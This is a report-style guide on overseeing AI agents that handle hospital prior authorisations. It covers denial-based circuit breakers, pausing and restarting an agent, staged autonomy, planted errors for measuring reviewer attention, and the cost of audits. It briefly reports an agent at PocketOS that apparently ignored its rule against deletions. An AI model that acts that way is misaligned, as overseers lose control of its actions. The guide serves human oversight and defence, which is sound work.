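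The monitoring plan assumed that insurers deny 8% of requests, but real rates are often higher. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal programme for older people, denied 12% of standard requests in 2025. If the hospital receives 400 decisions a day and insurers normally deny 12%, then

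expected denials = 400 × 0.12 = 48

standard deviation = √(400 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 6.5

limit = 48 + 3 × 6.5 = 67.5.

The breaker pauses the agent at 68 denials. If each decision were independent, chance alone would cause a pause about once every 16 months.

This breaker works well for sudden failures. If an insurer that receives a fifth of the requests changed its form and then denied all 80 it received that day, total denials would rise to about 118.

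The daily denial count is much worse at detecting a slow decline. If the agent's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, it would send eight more wrong requests a day. Even if insurers denied all eight, the expected number of denials would rise only from 48 to 56. The count would then reach 68 on about one day in 20, or about one day in 80 if insurers denied only half of the extra wrong requests. The running score for audits is better for this because it detects the same change in about 14 days on average.

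The limit also has to change with the number of decisions. If insurers answered 1,000 requests on the Monday after a holiday, the usual 12% would be 120 denials, and a fixed limit of 68 would stop an agent that was working normally. The same formula gives a limit of 151 for that day.

Each insurer needs its own baseline too. KFF found that six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied between 5% and 17% of standard requests. A separate breaker for each insurer can detect a failure that wouldn't show up in the total, but a limit of three standard deviations causes too many false alarms when the numbers are small. If the 400 decisions came equally from twenty insurers that each denied 12%, the formula would pause requests to an insurer at seven denials out of 20. One of the twenty breakers would then trip by chance about once a week. Raising the limit to nine would reduce this to about once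 every 200 days, and the breaker would still trip if a form change caused an insurer to deny all 20 requests.

A breaker based on denials can't act until insurers reply. KFF found a median response time of about one day for standard requests, though some large insurers took four. If every request suddenly became wrong, the agent would send about 400 before the first denials arrived if insurers took one day to reply, 1,600 if they took four, and 2,800 if they took the full seven days the federal rule allows.

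An insurer may also respond to missing evidence by asking for more information instead of denying the request. *Prior Authorization API*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, explains that insurers covered by the rule must approve a request, deny it for a specific reason or ask for more information. The breaker should therefore count requests for information, with their own baseline. When it trips, staff can sort the denials by reason. Forty denials for a missing diagnosis would suggest a problem with the agent, but if all forty cited a new medical criterion, the insurer's rules would be the likelier cause.

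Circuit breakers that use faster signals can stop the agent in the days before insurers reply. The hospital could pause the agent if it sends more than 100 requests in an hour, twice its usual rate, or if an insurer's website rejects five forms in a row. The monitoring plan already requires stopping the agent after one completed action outside its scope or one request with the wrong patient's data.

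### Stopping the agent

An agent should be stopped before anyone tries to repair its work. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing technology company Starkey, warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. After a denial, for example, the prior authorisation agent might resubmit the request with a different wrong diagnosis.

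*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that hospitals decide in advance who may pause and resume an agent and what will replace it. Published guidance on half-finished work and on the evidence needed for a restart is harder to find, so hospitals have to work out much of the procedure themselves.

Any clerk, nurse or on-call IT worker should be able to pause the agent without asking permission. An unnecessary one-hour pause delays about 50 requests by an hour, whereas an agent stopped an hour too late could send 50 wrong ones. Restarting is riskier, so it should require approval from both the authorisation manager and the patient safety officer.

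The pause should keep new orders in the queue and freeze any request in progress. A run takes about a minute, so only one or two requests are likely to be half-finished. Software should mark these as unsent, because a clerk who sees a completed form may assume the insurer has it. If the agent sent a request but received no confirmation, a clerk has to check the insurer's portal before sending it again. IT has to cancel any messages the agent scheduled for later, since another program may still deliver them.

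IT then revokes the agent's access token and blocks its logins to insurers' portals. This cuts off the agent even if it ignores instructions, as the one at PocketOS reportedly did with its rule against deletions. For an ordinary fault, IT can let the agent finish its current step first to avoid leaving a record half-written. If the agent has acted outside its scope, IT should revoke access immediately. Some governance tools can do this automatically when they detect a policy violation, according to TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*. IT should keep the agent's account and traces, because investigators will need them.

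Clerks now take over the urgent requests. At 15 minutes each, the 20 urgent requests take five hours a day. If clerks can spare 20 hours a day in total, they can also submit 60 routine requests, starting with the patients who have the earliest appointments. The other 320 requests wait each day, so a three-day pause leaves a backlog of 960. Someone should check that backlog every day for patients whose appointments are getting close.

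Meanwhile, IT uses the traces to find every run with the same fault, starting from when the fault began rather than from the first complaint. Clerks correct the affected requests, starting with those where a delay would do the most harm. They also have to correct any status notes the agent wrote and check whether another agent or a doctor has relied on them.

The authorisation manager sends the list of affected patients to the clinics that ordered their care. A doctor or nurse there should call any patient whose care is late or who received a wrong instruction, explain what happened and answer questions. If clerks corrected a request before the insurer replied and nothing was delayed, a call may only worry the patient. If a patient may have been harmed, the hospital should follow its usual process for disclosing medical errors.

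### What staff can reverse

TechTarget describes rollback tools that can return a database or files to a known safe state. This would suit a folder that only the agent uses. But restoring a whole EHR to its state at 9 a.m. would also erase everything doctors and nurses had entered since then, so staff usually have to correct the agent's entries one by one.

Some effects are beyond any rollback. Staff can only compensate for them, which means taking a new action to limit the damage.

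| Agent's mistake | What staff can reverse | What they can only compensate for |
|---|---|---|
| Put a message in the wrong queue | Move the message | Answer the patient sooner to make up for lost time |
| Sent a wrong request that is still undecided | Withdraw and resubmit it | Find another appointment if the delay cost the patient the first |
| Told a patient to fast unnecessarily | Nothing | Call the patient and treat any effects |
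| Cancelled an appointment | Restore it if the slot is free | Otherwise, offer the earliest alternative |
| Added the wrong drug to the medication list | Correct the list | Check and treat a patient who has already taken it |

A hospital can also appeal a denial. KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the denials that patients or providers appealed. It notes that the insurer may have been wrong not to approve these requests at once, or the original requests may have lacked documents. If the agent left out a letter, the hospital should send the letter as soon as it finds the omission.

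The difference affects how the hospital sets its limits. It can tolerate a few misrouted messages before a breaker trips because they are easy to move, but a single wrong instruction to a patient may justify a pause.

### Restarting it

Before restarting the agent, the team should reproduce the fault, show that the repaired agent handles the affected cases correctly, and confirm that clerks have dealt with the requests already sent. It should also replay ordinary cases, because a repair for one insurer can cause errors at another. If nobody can find the cause, the agent can resume only work that the fault couldn't have affected, unless a person approves every request.

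After the restart, it is better to test for the fault that caused the pause than to require a perfect record. An agent with its normal 2% error rate has only about a 5% chance of completing 150 requests without a mistake (0.98¹⁵⁰), so requiring a perfect record would nearly always keep a healthy agent switched off. If a clerk checks 20 new requests to the affected insurer and the fault doesn't recur, it probably affects fewer than 15% of them, because a fault that affected 15% would have only about a 4% chance of not appearing in 20 requests. The hospital can then return the agent's work in stages.

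Denials of requests the agent sent before the pause may keep arriving for a week. The breaker should count only decisions on requests sent since the restart, or those late denials could stop the repaired agent again.

### Rehearsing the stop

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that staff practice activating the stop and carrying out the fallback workflow at least once. It warns that the stop may not reach every part of the system, and that the fallback may depend on someone who doesn't work nights or weekends. The agent in the running example works seven days a week. If an alert on Friday evening goes only to a manager who returns on Monday, the agent will send another 800 requests before the manager sees it.

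An incident described by the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority shows how easily people can miss a failed alarm. At about ten on a Sunday night, a nurse noticed that her pager wasn't receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She told her unit director, tested the unit's other pagers and found that none worked. She posted another nurse at the heart monitors and checked with the nursing supervisor. Pagers had failed across the hospital, but no other unit had noticed. Engineers restored the pagers by half past midnight.

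The hospital should therefore send test alerts to the people on call, including at three in the morning, and time their responses. It can rehearse the technical stop on a test copy and count how many requests the agent sends after someone presses the button. Clerks should also prepare a few requests by hand in each exercise, because they may have forgotten how or lost their portal logins.

Hospitals need this practice for other system failures too. AHCJ's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* reports that ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, ranked being unprepared for a sudden loss of electronic systems second among its health technology hazards for 2026. A fallback that depends on the EHR won't help if a cyberattack disables both the EHR and the agent.

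### Reporting AI safety events

Hospitals already have systems for reporting patient safety events, but these often miss the role of AI. Hospitals often learn of such events from clinicians, patients and families, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a paper from Duke University's health policy institute (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). Patients usually can't see that an AI tool was involved, and staff may not know either or may blame something else. For example, if a scan is late because an agent sent the wrong diagnosis, the nurse may well report a scheduling problem. Software updates can also change the risks.

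The Pennsylvania authority found very few reports that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. In most of the AI-related reports in its limited sample, AI had helped prevent or detect a problem. This is weak evidence that AI is safe, because the authority can overlook a case if the report doesn't mention AI or name the software. The authority asks staff to include both.

An ECRI survey also suggests that many people don't know whether they have seen an AI error. Of 124 respondents, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI makes mistakes.

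Duke Health is adding an AI flag to its existing safety reports, so staff don't need to learn a separate system. When someone uses the flag, according to Joyce and colleagues, a clinical reviewer with AI expertise, a member of the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. They record the cause, the severity and any potential for harm, even if nobody was hurt. Staff can report other concerns, such as poor usability, to a central inbox.

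MedStar Health has a similar option, but Raj Ratwani, who directs its centre for human factors, calls it a "weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Staff can flag AI only if they realise it played a part, so MedStar is also working towards regular tests of its AI tools.

For agents that act, software can supply much of the missing information. When someone files a safety report, the reporting system could search the EHR's logs for any agent that recently changed the patient's record or sent something on the patient's behalf, and attach the run numbers. These would show only that an agent had acted, so a reviewer would still have to read the trace to judge whether it caused the problem. Software could also draft a report when a circuit breaker trips or an audit finds a critical error, without waiting for a nurse or patient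 to notice. The hospital could send serious or unusual cases to ECRI, which shares its findings with whoever reported the case. ECRI expanded its national reporting network in August 2026 to cover AI errors and near misses.

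## Moving from approval of each action to review afterwards

A hospital that can quickly stop its agent and correct the agent's work can require advance approval for fewer actions. The number depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the people who approve its work would notice.

### Four stages of authority

A prior authorisation agent could start by preparing requests that nobody sends, while clerks do the work as before. It could then propose requests for approval, later submit some without approval, and eventually take on riskier or less familiar work.

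| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Monitoring | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs silently | Good results on a replay of past cases; read-only access | Auditors compare its requests with the clerks' | It tries to send or change anything |
| Proposes, and a clerk approves | An error rate close to the clerks' over several hundred comparisons | Override rate, review times, planted errors | Auditors find many more errors than in the silent stage |
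| Acts alone on routine, reversible cases | An audited error rate below the hospital's limit for that type of request; a tested way to pause | Random audits, denials, drift checks | An audit limit is crossed, or the vendor changes the model |
| Takes on wider authority | New evidence from the earlier stages for each addition | Extra audits of whatever is new | The additions do worse than the established work |

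*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a similar scale with five levels. The most important boundary for monitoring is between "human-confirmed execution", where a person authorises each case, and "bounded delegated action", where nobody authorises each case at the time. Levels apply to each task and action within its workflow, not to the agent as a whole, so one agent can submit knee scan requests on its own while a clerk still approves its urgent requests. Greater autonomy is optional, so a hospital can keep an agent at the approval stage permanently. Nobody has yet shown that the scale makes care safer, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests, including tests of whether different people would assign the same level.

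Silent running shows how the agent handles the hospital's own charts without putting patients at risk. When the agent's request differs from the clerk's, an auditor who doesn't know which is which should decide between them, because the clerk may be wrong. The hospital can also use the comparison to measure how often its clerks make mistakes. Silent running can't show how an insurer would have answered the agent's request, because that request is never sent.

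An agent that phones patients can't run silently, because each call is already an action. UC San Diego Health made more than 500 test calls before its AI began calling patients to prepare them for colonoscopies, according to Healthmonix, a health care analytics company. It also analysed possible failures and had nurses try to make the system go wrong. The AI started in December 2025 and had completed more than 4,000 calls by May, while no-show rates fell from 10–15% to about 6%. Other changes at the clinic could explain part of the fall, but the no-show rate is still a better measure of whether the calls help than the number of calls.

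A pilot's best-known figure may not be the one that matters for safety. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that Duke is extending a voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In the pilot, the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. That figure is a good measure of how much work the agent takes off nurses. To decide whether to give the agent more authority, a hospital would also want to know how many of the calls the agent kept should have gone to a nurse.

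Returning to approval of each action shouldn't require proof that the agent has failed. A new model is reason enough to do so while staff test it. Liu and Liu similarly propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that supported it no longer hold.

Going back to approving each request requires enough staff. If a careful approval takes five minutes, approving all 400 daily requests takes about 33 hours. Clerks with a combined 20 spare hours a day could approve only 240, so the hospital might have to bring back approval for one insurer or type of request at a time.

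### What human approval catches

Approval is only a safe starting point if the people who give it notice errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

The review's clearest experimental estimate comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested score for how suspicious each image looked, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

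| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Missed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 55% |

Even the most experienced group gave the wrong score to more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion. The study is strong evidence that bad advice can mislead experts, but its percentages don't transfer directly to a hospital. The study didn't use a real AI product, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, compared with 2% for the prior authorisation agent. Clerks who see an error only once in 50 requests might be even less alert, but a wrong date on a form might also be easier to spot than a wrong score for a mammogram.

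Evidence on written drafts is less direct. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use generative AI for documentation, respondents reported checking 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, and those who had already seen errors checked more. Some clinicians may have sensibly focused on the passages most likely to be wrong, but the survey data can't show whether they did this or were complacent. The survey also didn't measure how many errors remained after checking.

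Human review can still be very effective. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which people's corrections cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to look for them. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to notice, because the reader has to recognise what isn't there. This is a concern for prior authorisation, where a missing test result is a typical mistake.

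How much the hospital gives up when it stops approving every request depends on how many errors its clerks catch. If they missed 80%, as the inexperienced radiologists did, they would still approve six or seven of the agent's eight wrong requests a day, and the hospital would be spending 33 hours a day to stop one or two. If they missed only 10%, they would stop about seven.

A middle course is for clerks to approve only the requests that the automated judge flags before submission. The judge flags 27 requests a day, including most of the wrong ones, and clerks need four and a half hours to read them. About a quarter of the flagged requests are wrong, which should make it easier for clerks to stay alert.

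### Reading the override rate

The override rate is the share of proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that a rate near zero may mean that approval has become a rubber stamp. It may also mean that the agent is very good. If reviewers override only requests that are really wrong, then

override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch.

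The hospital knows only the left-hand side, so it needs another measurement to separate the two quantities on the right. It can get one by having a member of the quality team plant errors, such as a changed date or a swapped letter, in some of the requests that await approval. Software holds those requests back whatever the reviewer decides. The table shows two hospitals whose override rates are the same when the planted cases are excluded.

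| | Attentive reviewers | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Planted errors caught | 48 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Agent's implied error rate | 0.8% | 2% |
| Wrong requests approved, at 400 requests a day | About one a week | About five a day |

Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 20 of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 28% to 54%, which would put the agent's error rate between 1.5% and 2.9%. That range is still narrow enough to tell the two hospitals apart.

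Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when, and managers should use the results to improve the task, not to punish individuals. Otherwise reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly unusual. For medication orders, the hospital should plant errors only in a test copy of the EHR, because a planted overdose that reached a live chart could kill someone.

Review times can help explain a poor result. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of a person who approves an order in under five seconds, which is too quick for real oversight. A single clerk who approved all 400 requests in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each, so the hospital should consider whether the workload is too heavy before it blames the clerk. A long review time is weak evidence of a careful review, since the clerk may have answered the phone with the request on screen. Checking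 the access log to see whether the clerk opened the attached letter is more informative.

The same chapter recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning as well as the proposed action. But a plausible explanation can sway reviewers, as it can auditors, so the screen could instead show the physiotherapy date from the letter next to the insurer's rule.

A high override rate can be misleading too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages, so clinicians may have made some edits just to shorten them. If a hospital counts a shorter greeting and a corrected dose as the same kind of override, it will learn little about safety, so reviewers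 should mark which changes were material.

### Deciding on one type of request

The prior authorisation agent already submits routine scan requests on its own. Suppose the hospital adds heart ultrasounds, about 60 a day, and at first has a clerk approve each request. The manager now wants to drop the approval step, which would save clerks five hours a day and mean that requests no longer wait for a clerk.

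Auditors have read ten random ultrasound requests a day for 30 days and found no errors in the 300. They read the agent's original proposals, not the versions the clerk had corrected. The hospital was about to remove the clerk, so it needed to know how accurate the agent was alone, and the corrected versions would have measured the agent and the clerk together.

After 300 audits in a row without an error, the error rate for requests like these is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. If auditors miss a quarter of errors, that limit rises to about 1.3%. An agent with a 2% error rate would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing all 300 audits, so this agent is evidently better at these requests than at its other work. As with a restart, though, requiring a perfect record for every type of request would be too strict, because clerks may get more than 2% wrong.

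The 300 audits leave several questions unanswered:

- **A new insurer.** The audits say nothing about an insurer that wasn't in the sample, and little about a small one. If an insurer received 5% of the requests, about 15 audits covered it, and 15 clean audits can't rule out an error rate as high as 18%.
- **A new model version.** The audits don't cover it, so even if it passes a replay, clerks should approve its live requests until new audits support it.
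- **Rare errors with grave consequences.** A mistake that occurs once in 2,000 requests had only a 14% chance of appearing in the sample. At 60 requests a day, it would happen about 11 times a year.

The agent could reasonably submit routine heart ultrasound requests without a clerk's approval when they go to the insurers that made up most of the sample. Clerks would still approve urgent requests and those to other insurers, and software would still check that every attachment belongs to the right patient. There is a strong case for keeping approval of urgent requests, because the audit in the earlier example found errors in 5% of them even after a clerk had approved them.

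Before the hospital drops the approval step, it should decide what would make it restore that step. If auditors keep reading ten ultrasound requests a day, it could restore approval after five or more errors in a fortnight's 140 audits. With a true error rate of 1%, this would happen by chance in about one fortnight in 70. If the rate rose to 5%, the chance of reaching five errors in a given fortnight would be about 83%. A single grave error, such as a mix-up with another patient's letter, would still trigger the pause procedure at once.

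### The dispute over delegation

Evidence of this kind can show how well an agent performs a task, but people also disagree about which tasks an agent should have. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, published a framework for clinical agents in October 2026. According to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), the framework covers which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. It requires agents that perform clinical functions to be supported by evidence and to maintain high-quality performance. The second requirement makes an agent's authority depend on monitoring, because someone has to keep measuring its work to know whether it still meets the requirement.

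The AMA also wants firm limits. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop", as Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reported in August. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes new policy that rules out licensing AI as a physician. A resolution that the AMA (2026) received in March called for it to draft model legislation against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Such a law would probably conflict with Utah's plan to let Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor authorising each one.

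Roberts and Kowalczyk, who write for the EHR Association and the health technology society HIMSS, put more weight on limits and records than on approval. They argue that agents have been shown to be capable but not reliable. One of their examples is MIRA, an agent that took histories, ordered tests and planned treatment in a simulated EHR. Its developers called for real-world validation before such a system is used in practice. Roberts and Kowalczyk expect most of the near-term value to come from narrow agents for work such as referrals and prior authorisation, not from autonomous diagnosis. They would specify which tools an agent can call, which systems it can write to, and what must be true before each action, and would supervise it by reviewing the record of its actions.

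This approach suits work that staff can undo. It is much weaker for a wrong prescription, because even a perfect record only helps people explain the harm afterwards. Both authors work for health software companies, which would benefit if hospitals accepted agents on these terms, though their caution about reliability goes against that interest.

Epic is considering work closer to diagnosis and treatment. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the company is exploring agents that would help health systems manage care and reduce appointment delays while staff are under pressure. Its current, more limited tool for outpatient visits draws insights from patients' records and was first used by Ochsner Health in Louisiana, according to *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026). Epic also plans to connect its software with outside agents in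 both directions in 2027. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that discussion of the plan focused on which tasks outside software could perform, who would control access and who would pay. A hospital may soon have to set stages of authority for agents that neither it nor its EHR vendor built.

In an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030. Whyte told Axios in response that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine.

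The two sides probably disagree little about prior authorisation, which is administrative and partly reversible. They are further apart on routine visits, where an agent might have to decide whether a cough needs an X-ray or whether to change a blood pressure drug. The AMA sees a physician's judgement as part of what the patient should receive, while Emanuel and colleagues see it as one way to get a good result, which a hospital should replace if another way works better. More accurate agents would weaken the AMA's practical objections but might not change its view of the doctor's role.

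They also differ in how much weight they give to delay. If a hospital counts only the agent's mistakes, more review always looks safer. But patients can also come to harm while they wait for a person to approve something, or for an appointment. In the running example, suppose clerks catch 60% of the eight wrong requests a day, and each wrong request would have cost a patient seven days. Approval then saves

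8 × 0.60 × 7 ≈ 34 patient-days of delay.

But all 400 requests have to wait for approval. If the average wait is half a day, approval adds 200 patient-days of delay, about six times what it saves. The added and saved delays are equal when the average wait is about two hours. A hospital with enough clerks to approve requests within an hour would reduce total delay, while one that leaves them overnight would increase it. Counting days treats every patient alike, but delays and errors both do more harm when a request is urgent, so the result supports a fast approval step for urgent requests.

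The same comparison is harder for routine visits. An agent that can see patients tomorrow may miss a cancer that a doctor would have found, but if they have to wait two months for the doctor, the cancer may be found too late. Measuring the agent's accuracy isn't enough to settle this. A trial could offer some patients on a waiting list a visit with an agent, with a doctor reviewing each case soon afterwards, while the others wait as usual. Researchers would have to follow both groups from the day they asked for an appointment, so that they counted harm during the wait as well as the agent's mistakes.

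## Staffing, cost and legal duties across many deployments

A hospital that finds its first agent useful will probably add others for referrals, billing, scheduling and the patient inbox. Each needs owners, a monitoring plan and people to check its work, and checking them all can soon take more hours than the staff have.

### From one agent to a hundred

In the running example, staff audit 20 requests a day at ten minutes each, which takes 3.3 hours. If the hospital ran 100 agents and audited each in the same way, it would need

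100 × 20 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 hours a day.

That is about 42 eight-hour shifts every day, or 58 people who each work five days a week. At $100 an hour, the rate the Hyperscribe team assumed for clinicians, the audits would cost about $12 million a year. Clerks and coders cost less, but few hospitals could afford the audits even at half that price.

False alarms also increase with the number of agents and measures. The slower of the two CUSUM tests described earlier raises a false alarm about once every 15 months. A hundred agents with one such test each would produce about 80 a year. If every agent had nine measures with that false alarm rate, staff would investigate about two a day.

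Updates create sudden peaks of work. If 30 of the agents use the same model and the vendor replaces it, IT has to replay test cases for all 30 at about the same time. If 14 results change for each agent and a person needs ten minutes to read each one, staff have 70 hours of reading before they can approve the update.

### What sharing can save

Shared telemetry mostly saves set-up work. IT can write the wrong-patient check once, apply it to every agent that attaches documents, and find every run that used an outdated file with one search. But an auditor still needs ten minutes to compare each request with the chart.

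Shared measures, such as days to discovery, help a manager decide which of the 100 agents needs attention first. They work less well for accuracy, and each agent's owner still has to set that agent's accuracy limits.

Action tiers can save far more. The hospital might divide its agents like this:

| Agents | Number | Audits per agent per day | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read charts or route messages (tiers 1 and 2) | 60 | 2 | 20 |
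| Submit routine requests (tier 3) | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Need approval before each action (tier 4) | 10 | 20 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | | 103 |

This cuts the audit by more than two-thirds, not counting the hours for approving tier 4 actions, but it also slows detection. Noticing that an error rate has doubled from 2% to 4% takes about 390 audits, which means 20 days at 20 audits a day, 39 days at ten and more than six months at two. Six months may be acceptable for an agent that routes messages, because staff usually notice a misrouted message within hours.

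Pooling the audits of similar agents saves more. If twelve departments run copies of the same prior authorisation agent, auditors could read 20 requests a day across all twelve instead of 240, which saves nearly 37 hours a day. They would still notice a fault in the shared model, but they could easily miss a fault in one department's copy. If one copy had the wrong settings and a 10% error rate, the average error rate across the twelve would rise only from 2% to 2.7%. Auditors would see fewer than two of that copy's requests a day and find one of its errors about every six days. It makes sense to audit each copy separately for its first few weeks and after any change to its settings.

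Staff still have to review the requests that automated judges flag. A judge that flags 27 requests a day for each of 100 agents would create 450 hours of reading a day, more than the full random audit would. The hospital would have to limit the flags to serious errors, or use judges only for the agents that could do the most harm.

### Who does the work

According to IHI's *AI Monitoring*, some health systems make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional responsible for each model. The article gives an example of why one specialist isn't enough. A model for predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital passed the data scientists' main test, which measured how well it ranked patients by risk. An oversight committee then asked how often its high-risk flags were correct. Most were wrong, so a care team would soon have learned to ignore them.

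For the prior authorisation agent, the authorisation manager can take the clinical lead's place because the work is administrative. The manager decides what counts as an error and whether to pause the agent. The data scientist chooses the sample sizes and checks the automated judge's assessments against those of auditors. The IT owner looks after accounts, permissions and software versions.

A central team should manage what the agents share, including the register, the trace store, the replay tools and the standard contract terms. It also needs the authority to pause an agent whose owner doesn't respond to an alert. It shouldn't set the clinical limits, because a central analyst is unlikely to know how much a three-day delay matters before a particular operation.

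Data scientists are likely to be the scarcest of these people. If each agent takes half a day of a data scientist's week, one person can cover ten agents, and the hospital needs ten data scientists to cover 100. IHI suggests using universities or outside consultants as alternatives to employing data scientists, and says most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved.

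### Seventeen algorithms at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic has published one of the most detailed accounts of monitoring many systems at once. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms that Mayo built for tasks such as outlining organs and measuring kidney stones. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Software alerts IT staff to technical failures every day. Each week the team reviews how much people use the algorithms, how often they fail and whether the images have changed. Every algorithm also has an annual review that includes user feedback.

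The team has to watch each algorithm separately because the volumes are uneven. One algorithm accounts for nearly four-fifths of all runs, while ten of the 17 run fewer than 100 times a week. When the algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain stopped receiving scans, total runs would have fallen by only about 0.3%. Staff noticed because a weekly email listed the count for each algorithm. The description on the scans had changed, and the routing software did not recognise the new one.

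An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and each case looked different in the individual reports. In the annual review, the team compared a year of cases and found that most failures involved very large images or very thin slices, often from a new type of CT scanner. The team then changed the routing rules to exclude those images. Specialists had been taking a median of 44 minutes to produce an outline when the algorithm failed, compared with 19 minutes when it worked.

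Mayo began this level of monitoring in spring 2024, more than four years after its first algorithm went into full use. Before then, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

Mayo's protection comes partly from its daily, weekly and yearly schedule, which other hospitals could copy, and partly from its staff. People review the output of all 17 algorithms, and the team relies on them to report wrong results because software can detect a crash but not a misplaced outline. An agent that submits requests without human review lacks this safeguard. Cook and colleagues give no staff hours or costs, so their account doesn't help another hospital set a budget.

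### Monitoring shared between hospitals

A hospital that can't afford a team like Mayo's might share one with other hospitals. In federated monitoring, each hospital analyses its own data and sends only summary results to a central service, so patient records stay at the hospital.

The main benefit of pooling audits for a small hospital would be a larger sample. If it audits four requests a day, it needs more than three months to reach 390 audits. Ten hospitals that use the same agent and audit four requests each per day would reach 390 in ten days. As with twelve departments in one hospital, pooling helps detect faults the hospitals share, such as a bad model update, but tends to hide a fault at just one of them.

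In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested the service in a simulation. They ran 1,462 old chest X-rays through two commercial AI products at two NHS trusts in the UK. FAMOS tracked changes in the images, changes in the AI's findings, and how often human readers accepted those findings. Results reached a dashboard in an average of 20 seconds.

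The service evidently works as software, but the test is weaker evidence that it detects real problems. It flagged 78 of 898 images at one site as unusual, and about 90% of those had quality problems, such as poor positioning. However, the researchers had set the threshold so that slightly fewer than a tenth of the images would exceed it, whatever their quality. They also ran many drift tests without correcting for the number of tests, and acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance.

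Using a model, the researchers estimated that human readers' acceptance of the AI's findings at one site rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. This could be growing automation bias or well-founded trust, and it's impossible to tell which from the study because nobody established which findings were correct. A hospital could distinguish the two by planting errors in the AI's findings and measuring how often readers accept them.

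The most useful lesson came by accident, when the researchers extracted the second site's data too late and lost two of the three kinds of results for that site because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. If a hospital with the same setting discovered in June that an agent had been misreading a form since March, it would no longer have the raw data from when the error began.

Both trusts are large, so the study doesn't show that a small hospital could run the service. Luis and colleagues leave costs and staffing to future work. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

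### What the vendor sees

Mayo can inspect its algorithms because it built them, but most hospitals will buy their agents from vendors. The vendor will see the prompts, the internal steps and failures at other customers, while the hospital will see the charts, the denials and what happens to patients.

The vendor's view across customers matters most for rare faults. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 would appear about every 250 days at the hospital in the running example. A vendor with 50 such customers could see it about every five days if the customers reported it.

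Contract terms can close much of the gap:

| Term | What the contract should specify |
|---|---|
| Model changes | Two weeks' notice and access to the new version for a replay; same-day notice for urgent security fixes |
| Logs | A daily copy of every trace with the agreed fields, and access for a set period after the contract ends |
| Pausing | The hospital may stop the agent at any time without penalty, including anything that runs on the vendor's servers |
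| Description | Training data, test results and known limits, updated with every new model |
| Faults elsewhere | Prompt notice of any serious fault that another customer finds |

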